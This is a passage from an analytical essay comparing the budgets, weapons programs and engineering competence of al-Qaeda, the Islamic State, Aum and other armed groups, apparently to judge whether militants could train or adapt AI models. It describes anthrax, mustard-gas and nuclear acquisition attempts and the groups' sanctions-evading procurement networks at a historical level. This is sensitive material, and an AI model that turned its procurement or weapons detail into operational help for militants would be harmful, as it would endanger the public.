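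The annual figure is uncertain. It is an estimate of al-Qaeda's spending, and investigators could also use it for income only because the group seems to have saved so little. In April 2001 the CIA admitted that it could not value bin Laden's assets with any confidence or say how much donors gave. In November 2002 the official who coordinated the government's work on terrorist finance wrote that the Treasury secretary could not have told Congress who funded al-Qaeda. The CIA objected that it knew more than it could release. Much of the later information came from prisoners, who may have lied or had outdated knowledge. The true figure could easily have been half or twice the estimate, but the staff found no evidence that it was in the hundreds of millions.

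Al-Qaeda's largest expense was its payments to the Taliban, which were $10 million to $20 million a year according to the chapter on spending and about $20 million according to the summary by Roth and colleagues. That left between $10 million and $20 million for everything else: fighters' pay, training camps, propaganda, support for families, gifts to allied groups, attacks and any work on new weapons.

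Al-Qaeda watched this remaining money closely. Sheikh Qari Sa'id, a trained accountant with a reputation for being stingy, ran its finance committee. He reportedly refused to pay $1,500 for a trip to Saudi Arabia to get visas for the September 11 attacks, and bin Laden had to overrule him. Sa'id probably didn't know what the trip was for. Al-Qaeda's attacks were cheap. The 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa cost about $10,000, not counting the cost of its training camps.

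Moving large sums was also awkward. Afghanistan's banks barely functioned, so al-Qaeda relied on couriers and on hawala, a system in which a broker takes cash in one country and a partner pays it out in another. In one reported case a money changer moved $1 million from the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan, and couriers then carried it over the border. These methods work for wages and bribes, but they are a poor way to pay for millions of dollars of specialized equipment when the seller checks who its customers are.

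### After the invasion

Al-Qaeda's income fell after 2001 as governments killed or captured its fundraisers and the brokers who moved its money. It fell again after the group attacked Riyadh in May 2003, because the Saudi government began to police donations and some Saudis became more careful about giving. But the 9/11 Commission's staff found evidence that donations rose substantially when the United States attacked Afghanistan.

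Expenses fell too, since al-Qaeda no longer paid for the Taliban or large camps. By 2004 intelligence analysts thought the budget might be only a few million dollars a year, and they called even that estimate tentative. It covers the central organization, not the regional branches that raise their own money today. A few million dollars could pay for many bombings, but the finance committee had probably dissolved by then, a shortage of trusted couriers caused long delays, and nobody could have relied on the next year's money to keep a laboratory staffed.

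### Shopping for a nuclear weapon

Al-Qaeda's interest in nuclear weapons dated from its years in Sudan. Jamal al-Fadl, a defector, told a New York court in 2001 that in about 1993 the group was ready to pay $1.5 million for uranium that supposedly came from South Africa. Al-Fadl saw the container but not its contents, and accounts conflict on whether the sale went through. According to RAND, al-Fadl did not know. Mowatt-Larssen, in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010), treats the sale as completed and reports that al-Fadl later heard that the uranium was genuine.

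The RAND study concludes that bin Laden's chief nuclear buyer, Mamdouh Mahmud Salim, fell for a fraud involving low-grade reactor fuel. Swindlers also sold the group "red mercury", a supposed nuclear material that was usually either imaginary or radioactive waste. Newspapers later reported far bigger purchases, including one of more than 20 warheads for $30 million in cash and some heroin, but nobody has verified these reports. The frauds are better attested, and they show that the group badly needed someone who could identify what it was buying.

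Al-Qaeda never found that person. Abdel Aziz al-Masri, who led its nuclear work in Afghanistan, was a chemical engineer and explosives expert who had reportedly taught himself about nuclear matters. The group also approached associates of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but they reportedly turned it down.

The most alarming contact was with Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had spent 38 years in Pakistan's civilian nuclear program and had run a reactor that made plutonium. Pakistan had forced him to retire because of his extremist sympathies, and he had set up a charity that worked in Afghanistan. In the summer of 2001 he sat at a campfire with bin Laden, talked about how al-Qaeda could build a nuclear bomb and drew a rough sketch of one. When bin Laden told him that an Uzbek militant group had obtained some radioactive material,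 Mahmood reportedly answered that the material was no use for a weapon.

Pakistan detained Mahmood that October at the request of the United States. When the CIA's director flew to Islamabad to press the matter, President Pervez Musharraf first replied that "men in caves can't do this", but then agreed to act. According to RAND, Mahmood probably lacked the specialized knowledge to build a weapon himself and may have been more useful for recruiting others. Every successful nuclear weapons program has relied on a team, RAND notes, while al-Qaeda had only a conversation with a reactor engineer.

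Documents from houses and camps in Afghanistan support this low estimate. David Albright, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, examined a manual called "Superbomb" and judged that its bomb design would not work even if the group had obtained plutonium. In May 2002 experts from the CIA and the Department of Energy found no credible information that al-Qaeda had acquired material for a bomb, according to *Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan*, part of the WMD Commission's 2005 inquiry into American intelligence.

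### Two anthrax teams

The biological program had better people and better management. Its head was Ayman al-Zawahiri, an Egyptian surgeon whose militant group merged with al-Qaeda in 1998. In early 1999 he recruited two men. Mowatt-Larssen's chronology gives the fullest account of them.

Rauf Ahmad was a mid-level biologist in the Pakistani government who sympathized with al-Qaeda's cause. His job was to buy equipment and set up a laboratory in Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan. Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a degree from a Californian university, worked on the anthrax. He came to al-Qaeda through Jemaah Islamiyah, an allied militant group in Southeast Asia. Al-Zawahiri seems to have trusted Sufaat, a committed militant, more than Ahmad, and gave him the larger role. Each man reported to al-Zawahiri separately, and neither team knew that the other existed.

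In August 2001 al-Zawahiri and the head of Jemaah Islamiyah inspected Ahmad's finished laboratory. Sufaat then spent a week briefing them on his work, which had reportedly produced a lethal strain. The American invasion began less than two months later and ended the program in Afghanistan.

Nobody has published a reliable budget for the weapons work. Press accounts of captured documents mention a start-up sum of a few thousand dollars, but that figure is unconfirmed, and the WMD Commission's public chapter gives none. Such a sum might have bought books, travel and some basic supplies. It would hardly have covered the work the WMD Commission describes at several sites, two of them with commercial equipment and specially trained operators. Still, the whole effort had to fit into a budget of $10 million to $20 million a year that also paid for an army, and it probably took only a small share.

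Al-Qaeda's chemical work was cruder. An Egyptian chemist known as Abu Khabab taught basic courses to hundreds of men in the camps, and the group experimented on dogs and rabbits. The war revealed little that analysts had not already assumed. They doubted that al-Qaeda could carry out an attack with advanced chemical weapons, and the chlorine bombs its Iraqi branch later used were not advanced. According to Mowatt-Larssen, the leaders had little interest in this sort of weapon. Al-Zawahiri called off a Bahraini cell's plan to release poison gas in the New York subway because he wanted "something better".

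### How serious was it?

Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who spent more than two decades in American intelligence, led the government's effort after 2001 to find out whether al-Qaeda had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. He argues that the group pursued them patiently and systematically for more than a decade. Senior leaders ran the important projects themselves, kept them secret from the rest of the organization and followed several routes at once so that one failure would not end the effort. In his view, al-Qaeda did not use crude poisons because it had no interest in small attacks. It chose weapons for the damage they would do to a particular target and was willing to wait for one that could match the September 11 attacks.

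Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons, reads the record very differently. For *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), he reviewed declassified documents and other sources on the Afghan program and concluded that al-Qaeda apparently never obtained a dangerous organism and had not begun laboratory work when American forces arrived. This finding is part of his broader complaint that the United States was spending billions on defense against germ attacks with almost no analysis of the threat, while influenza and malaria killed enormous numbers of people.

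The two men agree that bin Laden wanted such weapons. Much of Mowatt-Larssen's evidence is about intentions and organization, such as who reported to whom and what bin Laden said was a religious duty, while Leitenberg's conclusion is about what al-Qaeda achieved. Most of the evidence fits a group that was patient and well organized but a long way from success.

They do contradict each other on one fact, whether the anthrax project had any anthrax. The WMD Commission, which had access to classified reports, came closer to Mowatt-Larssen's view. It called the biological program "extensive" and "well-organized", and further advanced than analysts had thought before the war. It also cited reports that al-Qaeda had acquired several biological agents, possibly as early as 1999, and that it had isolated cultures of one of them, called "Agent X" in the public version, and could produce it in limited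 quantities. But the Commission added that the reliability of those reports was still in question. Mowatt-Larssen's account is not independent confirmation, because his entries on Ahmad, Sufaat and al-Masri rely heavily on the memoir of George Tenet, then the CIA's director. Al-Qaeda may well have had a culture, but there is no good evidence that it had a weapon.

Mowatt-Larssen's explanation of why no attack followed is harder to accept, because almost any outcome would fit it. He takes the fact that al-Qaeda didn't use a crude poison as evidence of higher ambitions, but using one would have counted as evidence of intent. He concedes that the leaders' claims may have been saber-rattling or deliberate deception, that a working nuclear bomb is extremely hard to get, and that al-Qaeda probably found anthrax harder to handle than it had hoped. He also recalls that in June 2003 the United States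 government warned of a high probability of an attack with such weapons within two years, but no such attack happened.

Leitenberg returned to such forecasts in *A review of the question of WMD terrorism*, criticizing public figures who had predicted mass-casualty attacks within five or ten years. They included Graham Allison, the Harvard political scientist who wrote the foreword to Mowatt-Larssen's report. The results favour Leitenberg's side of the argument, but the record on detection should make sceptics uncomfortable. A few people with ordinary laboratory equipment worked on the Agent X program for two years in a country that American analysts were watching. An official in the CIA's counterterrorism center told the WMD Commission that American intelligence had "entirely missed" the program's size and scope, and might never have known about it without a couple of papers found in Afghanistan.

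The program also ended because of an invasion, so its failure is less informative than Aum's. Aum worked for about five years, on and off, and produced tons of a harmless liquid. Al-Qaeda's biologists had less than three years, and nobody can say what they would have achieved in ten. RAND found other causes of failure in the nuclear work that more time would not necessarily have fixed. The group lacked the right experts and could not judge what sellers offered, and managing such a program was a formidable task for an organization without a state. A British defense official told RAND that al-Qaeda "had too many projects running simultaneously".

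### The September 11 plot as a project

Al-Qaeda completed one long and complicated project, the September 11 attacks, and Mowatt-Larssen thinks it is the right model for the weapons programs. He describes the management of both as "Muhammed Atta-like", after the lead hijacker. He argues that analysts would have dismissed the September 11 plot as too elaborate for a terrorist group if anyone had described it to them beforehand.

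The September 11 plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*. This was less than 2% of al-Qaeda's annual budget. The figure excludes the camps where the group selected and trained the hijackers, because the camps would have existed anyway and the Commission's staff thought any estimate of the extra cost would be a guess.

Al-Qaeda had chosen the men from its Hamburg cell for the September 11 attacks by late 1999 or early 2000, and three of them became pilots. The first hijackers reached California in January 2000. The Hamburg pilots arrived in the United States that summer and enrolled in flight schools. Thirteen of the men who would overpower the crews arrived between April and June 2001. The project took a little under two years from selection to attack. About $300,000 passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts,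 and they spent most of it on flying lessons, rent, food, cars and travel.

Very few people ran the plot. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed led it from Pakistan and handed out much of the cash himself. His nephew, who worked for a computer wholesaler in Dubai, sent most of the transfers and kept the money in a laundry bag at home. A second man in the Emirates helped later, and a member of the Hamburg cell sent smaller amounts from Germany. Mohammed was annoyed when his nephew wired $70,000 at once, because he feared security services would notice. The nephew had not worried, since computer companies in Dubai often sent such sums. No transfer in the plot raised serious suspicion.

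The September 11 plot shows that a militant group can manage a long project well. Al-Qaeda's leaders kept the plot secret for almost two years, paid people on time across several countries, waited for results and carried on when things went wrong. When immigration officers at Orlando turned away one intended hijacker, the attack went ahead without him. Aum's leaders could not have managed such a project, since they twice dismantled their own laboratories in a panic.

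But the hijackers didn't have to develop anything. Other people had designed, built, fueled and maintained the aircraft, and the airlines flew them to within reach of the targets. Flight schools taught the pilots what they needed within months for an ordinary fee. The plan was unusual, but people already knew how to do each part of it, and the parts were separate enough that losing one man did not stop the rest. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to download a finished model and use it, whereas training one is closer to building the aircraft.

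Transfers of $5,000 to $70,000 were also small enough to go unnoticed among the billions of dollars that banks move every day. Payments to one supplier totaling tens of millions of dollars would be harder to overlook, unless the group ran a real business in that trade, as Aum did with computer parts.

Methods that suit a plot can be bad for research. Al-Qaeda kept the hijackers' support network small and told people only what they needed to know, so that an arrest would reveal little. Al-Zawahiri applied the same rule to his two anthrax teams. This protected each team from the other's mistakes, but the man equipping the laboratory could not ask the man working on the anthrax what equipment he needed, and neither could learn from the other's failed experiments.

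## The Islamic State: its revenue, arms workshops and chemical weapons

The Islamic State, also called ISIS, ISIL or Da'esh, grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. Between 2006 and 2009 American and Iraqi forces and local Sunni militias drove that branch out of most of the country, and the survivors went underground around the northern city of Mosul. They sent men into Syria's civil war, broke with al-Qaeda, and in June 2014 captured Mosul and proclaimed a state. About nine million people lived under its rule late that year, according to *The IS Economy* (Carlino, 2017).

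The Islamic State was better able to pay for a major technical program than any other militant group of recent decades. It taxed the people it ruled and had seized oil fields, factories and a large university, whereas bin Laden had lived on donations as a guest of the Taliban.

### About a billion dollars a year

The best-known estimate of the group's income comes from *Caliphate in Decline* (2017), which ICSR, a radicalization research center at King's College London, produced with fraud investigators from the accounting firm EY. It puts revenue at up to $1.9 billion in 2014 and up to $870 million in 2016. Both figures are the tops of ranges, but within weeks a Congressional Research Service briefing (2017) gave them as "approximately" $1.9 billion and "some" $870 million.

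King's College London (2017) drew on interviews with officials and experts, public statements, parliamentary testimony, press reports and some of the Islamic State's own documents. Many of these sources were repeating estimates, so the study's agreement with government figures is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The United States Treasury estimated the Islamic State's 2015 revenue at about $1 billion. Daniel Glaser, the Treasury official responsible for countering terrorist financing, told Congress that $500 million of this came from oil and perhaps $350 million from extortion and taxes, according to NDTV's *ISIS Made $1 Billion in Revenue in 2015*. Keller (2016), testifying for the State Department, gave the same breakdown but put the total at "at least" $1 billion. Carlino, drawing on several years of tracking by the commercial research firm IHS Markit, reports that revenue was around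 $80 million a month in mid-2015 and had fallen 80% by June 2017, which leaves about $16 million a month.

| Period | Estimated revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Up to $1.9 billion | ICSR and EY |
| 2015 | About $1 billion | United States Treasury |
| Mid-2015 | $80 million a month, or $960 million a year | IHS Markit, in Carlino |
| 2016 | At most $870 million | ICSR and EY |
| June 2017 | About $16 million a month, or $190 million a year | IHS Markit, in Carlino |

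These figures show little more than the scale and direction of the group's revenue. The U.S. Treasury Department thought the group had made perhaps $100 million from oil in 2014. In the summer of 2015 Glaser said the group was making $40 million a month from it, according to Fox News' *ISIS netted up to $1B in cash after taking over Mosul*. Sales may have risen that much, but the Americans had also learned more. A raid in May 2015 had killed the man who ran the group's oil business in eastern Syria and produced information that Glaser called a "treasure trove".

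Much of the 2014 total was loot that the Islamic State could take only once. Glaser estimated that the group took between $500 million and $1 billion from more than 90 banks when it overran Mosul. ICSR counts looting as revenue, so this money may make up between a quarter and a half of its $1.9 billion total.

### Why revenue followed territory

ICSR found that the group's main sources of income were taxes and fees, oil, and looting, confiscations and fines. All of these required land with people or wells on it, so the group lost income whenever it lost a town. ICSR found no hard evidence that foreign donations still mattered, and doubted that ransoms or stolen antiquities had ever brought in much. Because the group had few donors for a Gulf government to arrest, it was protected from the measures that had hurt al-Qaeda.

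Until 2015 the Iraqi government indirectly provided some of the Islamic State's revenue by continuing to pay its own employees in areas the group controlled. These salaries came to about $2 billion a year, according to the Washington Institute, and the group could tax whatever the employees spent. In autumn 2015 the American-led coalition began an air campaign against the group's oil wells, refineries and trucks. Aircraft also bombed buildings where the group stored cash.

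By early 2016, Carlino writes, monthly revenue had dropped by about 30%. Oil production had fallen from 33,000 to 21,000 barrels a day, and the population under the group's rule from nine million to about six million. ICSR reports that by November the group had lost 62% of its peak territory in Iraq and 30% in Syria. The group raised taxes on those who remained, but towns whose public employees no longer received salaries had less money to tax.

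In June 2016 Glaser told Congress that some fighters were leaving the battlefield because the group had cut or delayed their pay, and that corruption within the group was growing, as The Washington Times (2016) reports. A research project that had to pay its staff for two years would have begun when the group's revenue was high and ended during these pay cuts and delays.

### What was left after wages and government

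Pay for fighters was the largest expense, but nobody outside the group knew how large, and the estimates differ so much that some must be wrong. RAND calculated that 31,000 fighters at $100 a month would cost about $37 million a year, while 80,000 at $400 would cost $384 million. Glaser put the wage at $1,000 a month. At that rate, 31,000 fighters would have cost $372 million a year, and 80,000 would have cost $960 million, nearly everything the group earned in 2015.

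A budget from one province is more reliable. It shows that the group spent $5.6 million in Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, in January 2015, with 43.6% going to fighters' salaries. If the whole organization had spent a billion dollars in the same proportions, fighters would have received about $440 million. But Deir ez-Zor was an oil province near a front line, so other provinces may have divided their spending differently.

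The rest had to pay for a government. In WSVN's *Islamic State group’s business model near collapse*, Peter Neumann, who directed ICSR, listed roads, teachers and health services among the costs that al-Qaeda never had. The group spent little on them. Carlino cites research showing that only a limited part of its income went back into the local economy, and he thinks it saved some for later and sent some to affiliates abroad. It probably had more money to spare than al-Qaeda did, especially in the months after the bank seizures.

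The Committee of Military Development and Manufacturing, which ran the Islamic State's arms workshops, had a budget of just over $1 million a month, plus extra money for raw materials, according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*. Payroll records show more than 1,000 people in production. The regular budget comes to a little over $12 million a year, or slightly more than 1% of the group's 2015 revenue. If all of it had gone to wages, each of these workers would have received about $1,000 a month.

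We can only guess how much the leaders could have spent. Setting aside 5% of a year's income would have yielded $50 million in 2015, and in 2014 the money looted from banks could alone have covered that ten times over. So for about a year and a half, the group could probably have found $50 million to $100 million for a single project without missing payroll. That is in the range of the compute bill for a GPT-4-scale model, though a chip rental company would not have accepted looted cash. After the middle of 2016, the group could no longer have spared that much.

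### The workshops

Abu Abdullah al-Masri, one of the group's ideologues, wrote early on that the new state should build its own arms factories so that dealers could not exploit its dependence on them, according to Homeland Security Today. The best evidence of the group's arms production comes from Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons by examining them in war zones. In November 2016 its investigators traveled with Iraqi troops into the eastern edge of Mosul and spent six days in workshops that the group had just abandoned. Its report *Standardisation and quality control in Islamic State's military production* (2016) describes six of the workshops, ranging from a foundry of about 10,000 square meters to rooms of 30 square meters.

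Each workshop did one job. One cast the metal bodies of mortar rounds, another machined them to size, and a third filled them. Unfinished rounds traveled from site to site, so a mistake at the foundry could ruin the work of the later workshops. To prevent this, the group set up a Central Organization for Standardization and Quality Control, which issued manuals with target measurements and sent inspectors to every workshop. In August 2016 it ordered all the workshops to produce only to its standards. Inspectors put a printed label on each finished item and filled in its weight and date by hand.

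Managers reported each day's output on a standard form, along with the number of items inspectors had rejected, the reasons for any stoppage, and injuries to workers. The central office could use these forms to work out how much material it would need. Aum's leaders had no comparable reporting system, and its biologists brewed tons of liquid without establishing that it was poisonous.

The Islamic State wanted to look like a state, so it had reason to print forms even if its workshops did not follow them. The investigators therefore measured the weapons and found that the dimensions usually matched the manuals to within a tenth of a millimeter. These measurements are much better evidence than the paperwork alone that the workshops kept to their standards. But in one manual the main parts of a rocket could differ from their target weight by between 3% and 7%. A commercial manufacturer of delicate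 products would find that very loose, although it was evidently good enough for these rockets.

The investigators counted more than 5,000 rockets and mortar rounds in various stages of production, and more than 500 finished rounds that Iraqi troops had recovered. Most of the finished rounds were dated October 2016, when the battle for Mosul had already begun. The investigators inferred that total output in the preceding months was in the tens of thousands. This inference is reasonable, though it relies on evidence from one part of one city. James Beavan of Conflict Armament Research told von Hein in *'IS' weapons production unprecedented* that the quality was "way beyond what we have seen before" from an insurgent force.

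### Buying materials

The workshops needed identical ingredients to make identical weapons, and they could not produce those ingredients themselves. Except for locally available materials such as steel, most of what the investigators found came from shops and distributors in Turkey. The group bought in bulk, often repeatedly from the same supplier. Conflict Armament Research's *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020) traces goods to more than 50 companies in over 20 countries. Some of the goods were manufactured only six months before they turned up on a battlefield.

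In retrospect, the purchases look very odd. A small phone shop ordered six tonnes of an industrial chemical. A fertilizer dealer and an associate paid nearly $200,000 for 78 tonnes of a food additive, which went through the group's territory to two Syrian companies. A British company run by a member of the group bought specialized electronics in North America, and a luxury car-hire firm in Istanbul paid the bill of more than $18,000.

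Much of this trade passed through a few families near the Turkish-Syrian border, who received unrelated goods and held them until someone took them across. Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that these families knew who the real customer was. According to a captured report from the group's border office, the group used so few routes because its officials worked with established smugglers, who paid Turkish officials to let the goods through. Using the same routes made deliveries reliable, but it also meant that the police could have monitored much of the trade by watching a small number of places.

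Aum bought computer parts as an ordinary retailer. Getting supplies was harder for the Islamic State, which was under sanctions and at war with much of the world. It still kept its factories supplied for at least two years, though the goods were cheap and common and their sellers had no particular reason to ask questions.

### Drones

The group's best-known technical success, its use of small drones, came from the same committee. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, explains that the group bought commercial drones and added simple parts that let the drones drop small explosives. These were the kind of parts that a "sophisticated high schooler could put together", a phrase he quotes from earlier research.

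The drones had a large effect relative to the engineering they required. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, said that 70 drones were in the air on one day in early 2017 and that the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. That spring the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. The bombings killed more than a dozen people in all, according to military officials, and injured dozens more. In September observers reported only seven drone sightings.

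The Islamic State's drone program was planned, and had been for some time. Iraqi forces in Mosul found a four-page form with checks to make before and after each flight and a box for the type of mission. Fighters had filled in copies in 2015, at least a year before the bombing campaign, and bombing was already one of the mission types listed. The Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program* counts only 21 surviving documents, so nobody can tell how many units used the forms or whether anyone read them.

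Siful Sujan, a Bangladeshi who had run a computer business in Wales, organized part of the supply with his brother. Between October 2014 and August 2015 they used their own firms to order drone parts and other equipment from at least nine American and Canadian companies, usually paying by PayPal. A drone strike killed Sujan in Syria in December 2015, and within days police in Britain, Bangladesh and the United States arrested people connected to him. The drone campaign peaked more than a year later. Rassler notes that the drones Conflict Armament Research traced came from different sellers than the brothers had used, so the group probably had several supply networks and could keep operating if it lost one.

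Like the September 11 hijackers, the Islamic State used aircraft that other people had developed. It saw what a cheap product could do, bought it in quantity and trained people to use it. On this record, a competent militant group could also alter an open-weight model for its own purposes.

### From chlorine bombs to mustard gas

Chemical weapons were more difficult. Between late 2006 and mid-2007, the group's predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, set off a series of bombs containing chlorine, which was easy to find because Iraqis used it to treat water. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, recalled that the explosions killed people but the chlorine did not. American forces killed or captured many of the men responsible.

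When the Islamic State took Mosul seven years later, it gained control of the city's university. Much of the public evidence about what happened there comes from UNITAD, a United Nations team that collected evidence for trials of the group's members. According to UNITAD's *ISIL (Da’esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, the group seized laboratories, equipment and stores of chemicals and had its own scientists work with them. Other research teams worked in rural Anbar province and in the city of Hawija. Internal documents that UNITAD examined show that the group had planned the program and the university's part in it.

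UN News reports that hundreds of the committee's workers were assigned to chemical weapons and that the group advertised for scientists and technicians. Recruits came from countries including the United States, France, Britain and Belgium. Probably only a few were specialists. UNITAD's head told the Security Council that "small teams of qualified technical and scientific experts", some of them from abroad, had adapted and improved the program (Global Issues, *‘Turning point’ reached for survivors of ISIL crimes in Iraq*, 2021).

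One of them, Salih al-Sabawi, known as Abu Malik, had done such work before on a team in Iraq's state chemical facilities. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Team Accuses ISIS of Using Chemical Weapons in Iraq* reports this, citing a *Washington Post* account of what Kurdish intelligence officers had said. Aum had never found anyone with that kind of experience. An American air strike killed al-Sabawi in January 2015, so the Islamic State had him for only about seven months after it took Mosul.

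The program carried on without him. UNITAD says the program developed at least eight toxic substances and made two of them, chlorine and sulfur mustard (which blisters the skin), into usable weapons. At a briefing in 2023, its investigators had listed a third. Members of the group tested some of the poisons on prisoners to find out how much would kill. They also looked into anthrax, but UNITAD found no evidence that they used it. The group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, authorized chemical attacks and approved bonuses for the men who carried them out.

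On March 8, 2016, the group fired 42 projectiles at Taza Khurmatu, a small town in northern Iraq, and at least 27 of them contained mustard. Two children died and thousands of people sought treatment. Investigators have confirmed at least 12 other attacks in Iraq and have reports of another 35. No non-state group had previously made a banned chemical agent and combined it with a weapon that could be fired at a distance. But the mustard was much less concentrated than what armies used in the First World War.

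The program depended on sites that its enemies could find. In September 2016 American aircraft destroyed a former pharmaceutical factory near Mosul that commanders believed the group was using for chemical weapons. Iraqi troops retook Mosul's university in January 2017 and the rest of the city by July. UNITAD found no chemical attacks in Iraq after 2017. From 2015 on, the chemists had no laboratory where they could work undisturbed and perhaps improve their product.

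### A failure or an industry?

The Islamic State had tens of thousands of fighters, attracted some 40,000 foreign recruits over its lifetime and ruled a population larger than New York City's. It had a university, a chemical budget and its leader's personal support, yet it produced a poor version of a weapon that European armies had used a century earlier. The Arms Control Association calls the program "rudimentary". The group's largest known chemical attack killed two people, while Aum killed 13 in the Tokyo subway with one chemist's laboratory work. A sceptic would conclude that smaller groups have little hope if a group the size of a state could do no better.

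Paula Silfverstolpe, who led UNITAD's investigation, called it "the most sophisticated programme developed by non-State actors so far". The two descriptions hardly conflict, since other non-state groups' programmes were weak. UNITAD existed to support prosecutions and gave its full report on chemical weapons to Iraqi judges in confidence, so outsiders have to rely on its summaries for the payrolls and budgets.

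The field reports from Mosul describe an organization that is hard to call a failure unless one looks only at its mustard gas. The Islamic State made large numbers of weapons to common measurements at scattered sites, tracked its own mistakes, replaced suppliers and kept producing while an army was entering the city. Any large technical project needs these habits, and neither Aum nor al-Qaeda had them to anything like the same degree.

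The workshops were good at making many copies of other people's old designs. Workers could check the size of a part with a gauge, and inspectors could reject it if it was wrong. When the mustard agent was weak, the chemists could not learn why from paperwork. They needed someone who had solved the problem before, and time for failed attempts. Better management would have helped them use that person's experience, but it could not have replaced it.

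The chemical program was also small. It shared a budget of about $1 million a month with the makers of mortar rounds, whereas Aum had spent $30 million on a single plant. So the weak mustard doesn't show what the Islamic State could have achieved by spending a tenth of its income on chemical weapons. But al-Baghdadi clearly wanted these weapons and had the money, at least until 2016. His low spending suggests that the program lacked something that money could not quickly buy in Mosul.

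The group's attempts to find expertise elsewhere support the same conclusion. Besides the job advertisements, Rassler describes channels on the messaging service Telegram where the group asked engineers and scientists for help. In Australia, a self-taught enthusiast named Haisem Zahab wrote a 288-page report on a device to detect incoming missiles and sent it to the group. His contact told him he was dealing with a "corporation". Nobody has established that the group used anything he sent. Zahab went to prison for nine years.

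The Islamic State tried to buy what it needed for its most ambitious projects. Conflict Armament Research found that the group's buyers had purchased plans for a jet engine, hoping to build large, fast drones, and had approached outside suppliers about an automated anti-aircraft system. The investigators describe both as attempts. The group's workshops could make thousands of an item if they had a design and a way to check the result, but the group looked for a seller when they had neither.

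## Armed groups that completed hard engineering projects

Aum, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State all fell short on their most ambitious projects. Other armed groups have completed theirs, in some cases over decades and with an army hunting for them, so a violent organization can be competent at engineering.

*Designing Danger* (2016), a special issue of the Journal of Strategic Security, examines past hard engineering projects by armed groups to help judge how well such groups might exploit new technologies. START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, produced the studies with money from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In the introduction, Ackerman (2016) defines the term complex engineering effort, which also fits training a large AI model because that takes a mix of skills, equipment and coordination.

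The six cases are Aum's weapons, the Provisional IRA's mortars, smuggling submarines in Colombia, a cartel's radio network in Mexico, Hamas's tunnels and the nuclear smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, whose associates reportedly turned al-Qaeda away. The sample is not random, because groups that give up after a few months leave little to study. It can therefore show that success is possible, but not how often it happens. Khan's network is also a poor guide to what militants can do, because it grew out of a state weapons program.

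### Mortars and submarines

The Provisional IRA fought from about 1970 to the 1990s to end British rule in Northern Ireland, and it worked on homemade mortars for almost all of that time. The British Army numbered each model. We Are The Mighty, a popular military website, counts 15 models from the early 1970s on, or roughly one every year and a half, and a sixteenth that was closer to a different type of weapon.

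The mortars hit army barracks and even 10 Downing Street, the British prime minister's residence, but they remained unreliable. Rundle's *The PIRA Mark.10 Mortar* describes an attack in January 1990 on a base in the border town of Newtownhamilton. Only one of the four rounds landed inside the base, and it failed to explode. The IRA lost one launcher, which soldiers seized. The group could learn the same day that the rounds had failed and try to correct the next batch.

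*The Provisional Irish Republican Army and the Development of Mortars* (Ackerman, 2016) attributes the success of the IRA's mortar program to good organizational practices and to the group's access to materials, expertise and places to work. The praise for its organization is a little surprising, because in the early years the IRA's leaders struggled to control their units, which often made decisions with almost no input from above. A mortar program could survive weak central control because each unit could use whatever model it had, and one unit's mistake did not spoil another's weapons.

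Colombia's smugglers had more expensive failures. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia, or FARC, was a Marxist guerrilla army that made money from cocaine. When the authorities got better at tracking planes and speedboats in the 1990s and 2000s, traffickers turned to vessels that were harder to see. *Colombian Cartel Tactical Note #1* (Ramirez, 2014) traces the first signs of these vessels to 1993. *The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) and the Development of Narco-Submarines* (Jacome Jaramillo, 2016) describes how the designs developed over several phases, each with its own problems, into fully submersible vessels that could carry more than 10 tons of drugs.

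One narco-submarine can cost upwards of $10 million, according to *Narcosubmarines*, published by the maritime security organization CIMSEC. At an illustrative price of $10,000 a kilogram, 10 tons of cocaine would sell for about $100 million, so a single delivery could pay for the vessel and for several others seized by the navy or lost at sea. Small Wars Journal also describes the expense as a gamble justified by the return from one successful voyage.

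START's *New study examines FARC's development of narco-submarines* credits FARC's success to its money, people, influence, safe havens and culture of learning. How much of the engineering FARC did itself is less clear. CIMSEC's *Narcosubs* questions the usual account, in which a cartel or guerrilla army directs the work and hires naval engineers, who then recruit builders. Small Wars Journal reports that one FARC command ran most of the group's narco-submarine operations in the Pacific, but also describes a network of specialist builders. Police arrested one of them, Óscar Moreno Ricardo, known as the "King of the Semi-Submersibles", in 2022. If FARC got many of its vessels from people like him, it was more a good customer than a good engineering organization. The builders' networks also kidnapped trained naval engineers and forced them to help.

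### The Zetas' radio network

The radio network in Mexico is the most similar of these cases to a computing project, because specialists had to configure purchased electronics, connect them and keep them running over a large area. The Zetas, who owned the network, killed for profit and had no political or religious cause, so they were not militants in the sense used here. They began in the late 1990s as the armed wing of the Gulf Cartel, a drug-trafficking organization in northeastern Mexico, and many of them had deserted from the Mexican army's special forces.

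A former American official told Popular Science (*Radio Tecnico*) that the Zetas started building their radio network in Matamoros, on the Texas border, around 2004. It was at first a small cluster of radios and antennas for watching the police and rival gangs. After the government tightened security around sea and air routes, the cartel began bringing cocaine overland from Guatemala. To manage the longer route, the Zetas began extending the network around 2006, first along the Texas border, then down the Gulf coast and finally inland. By 2008 it was working in most Mexican states.

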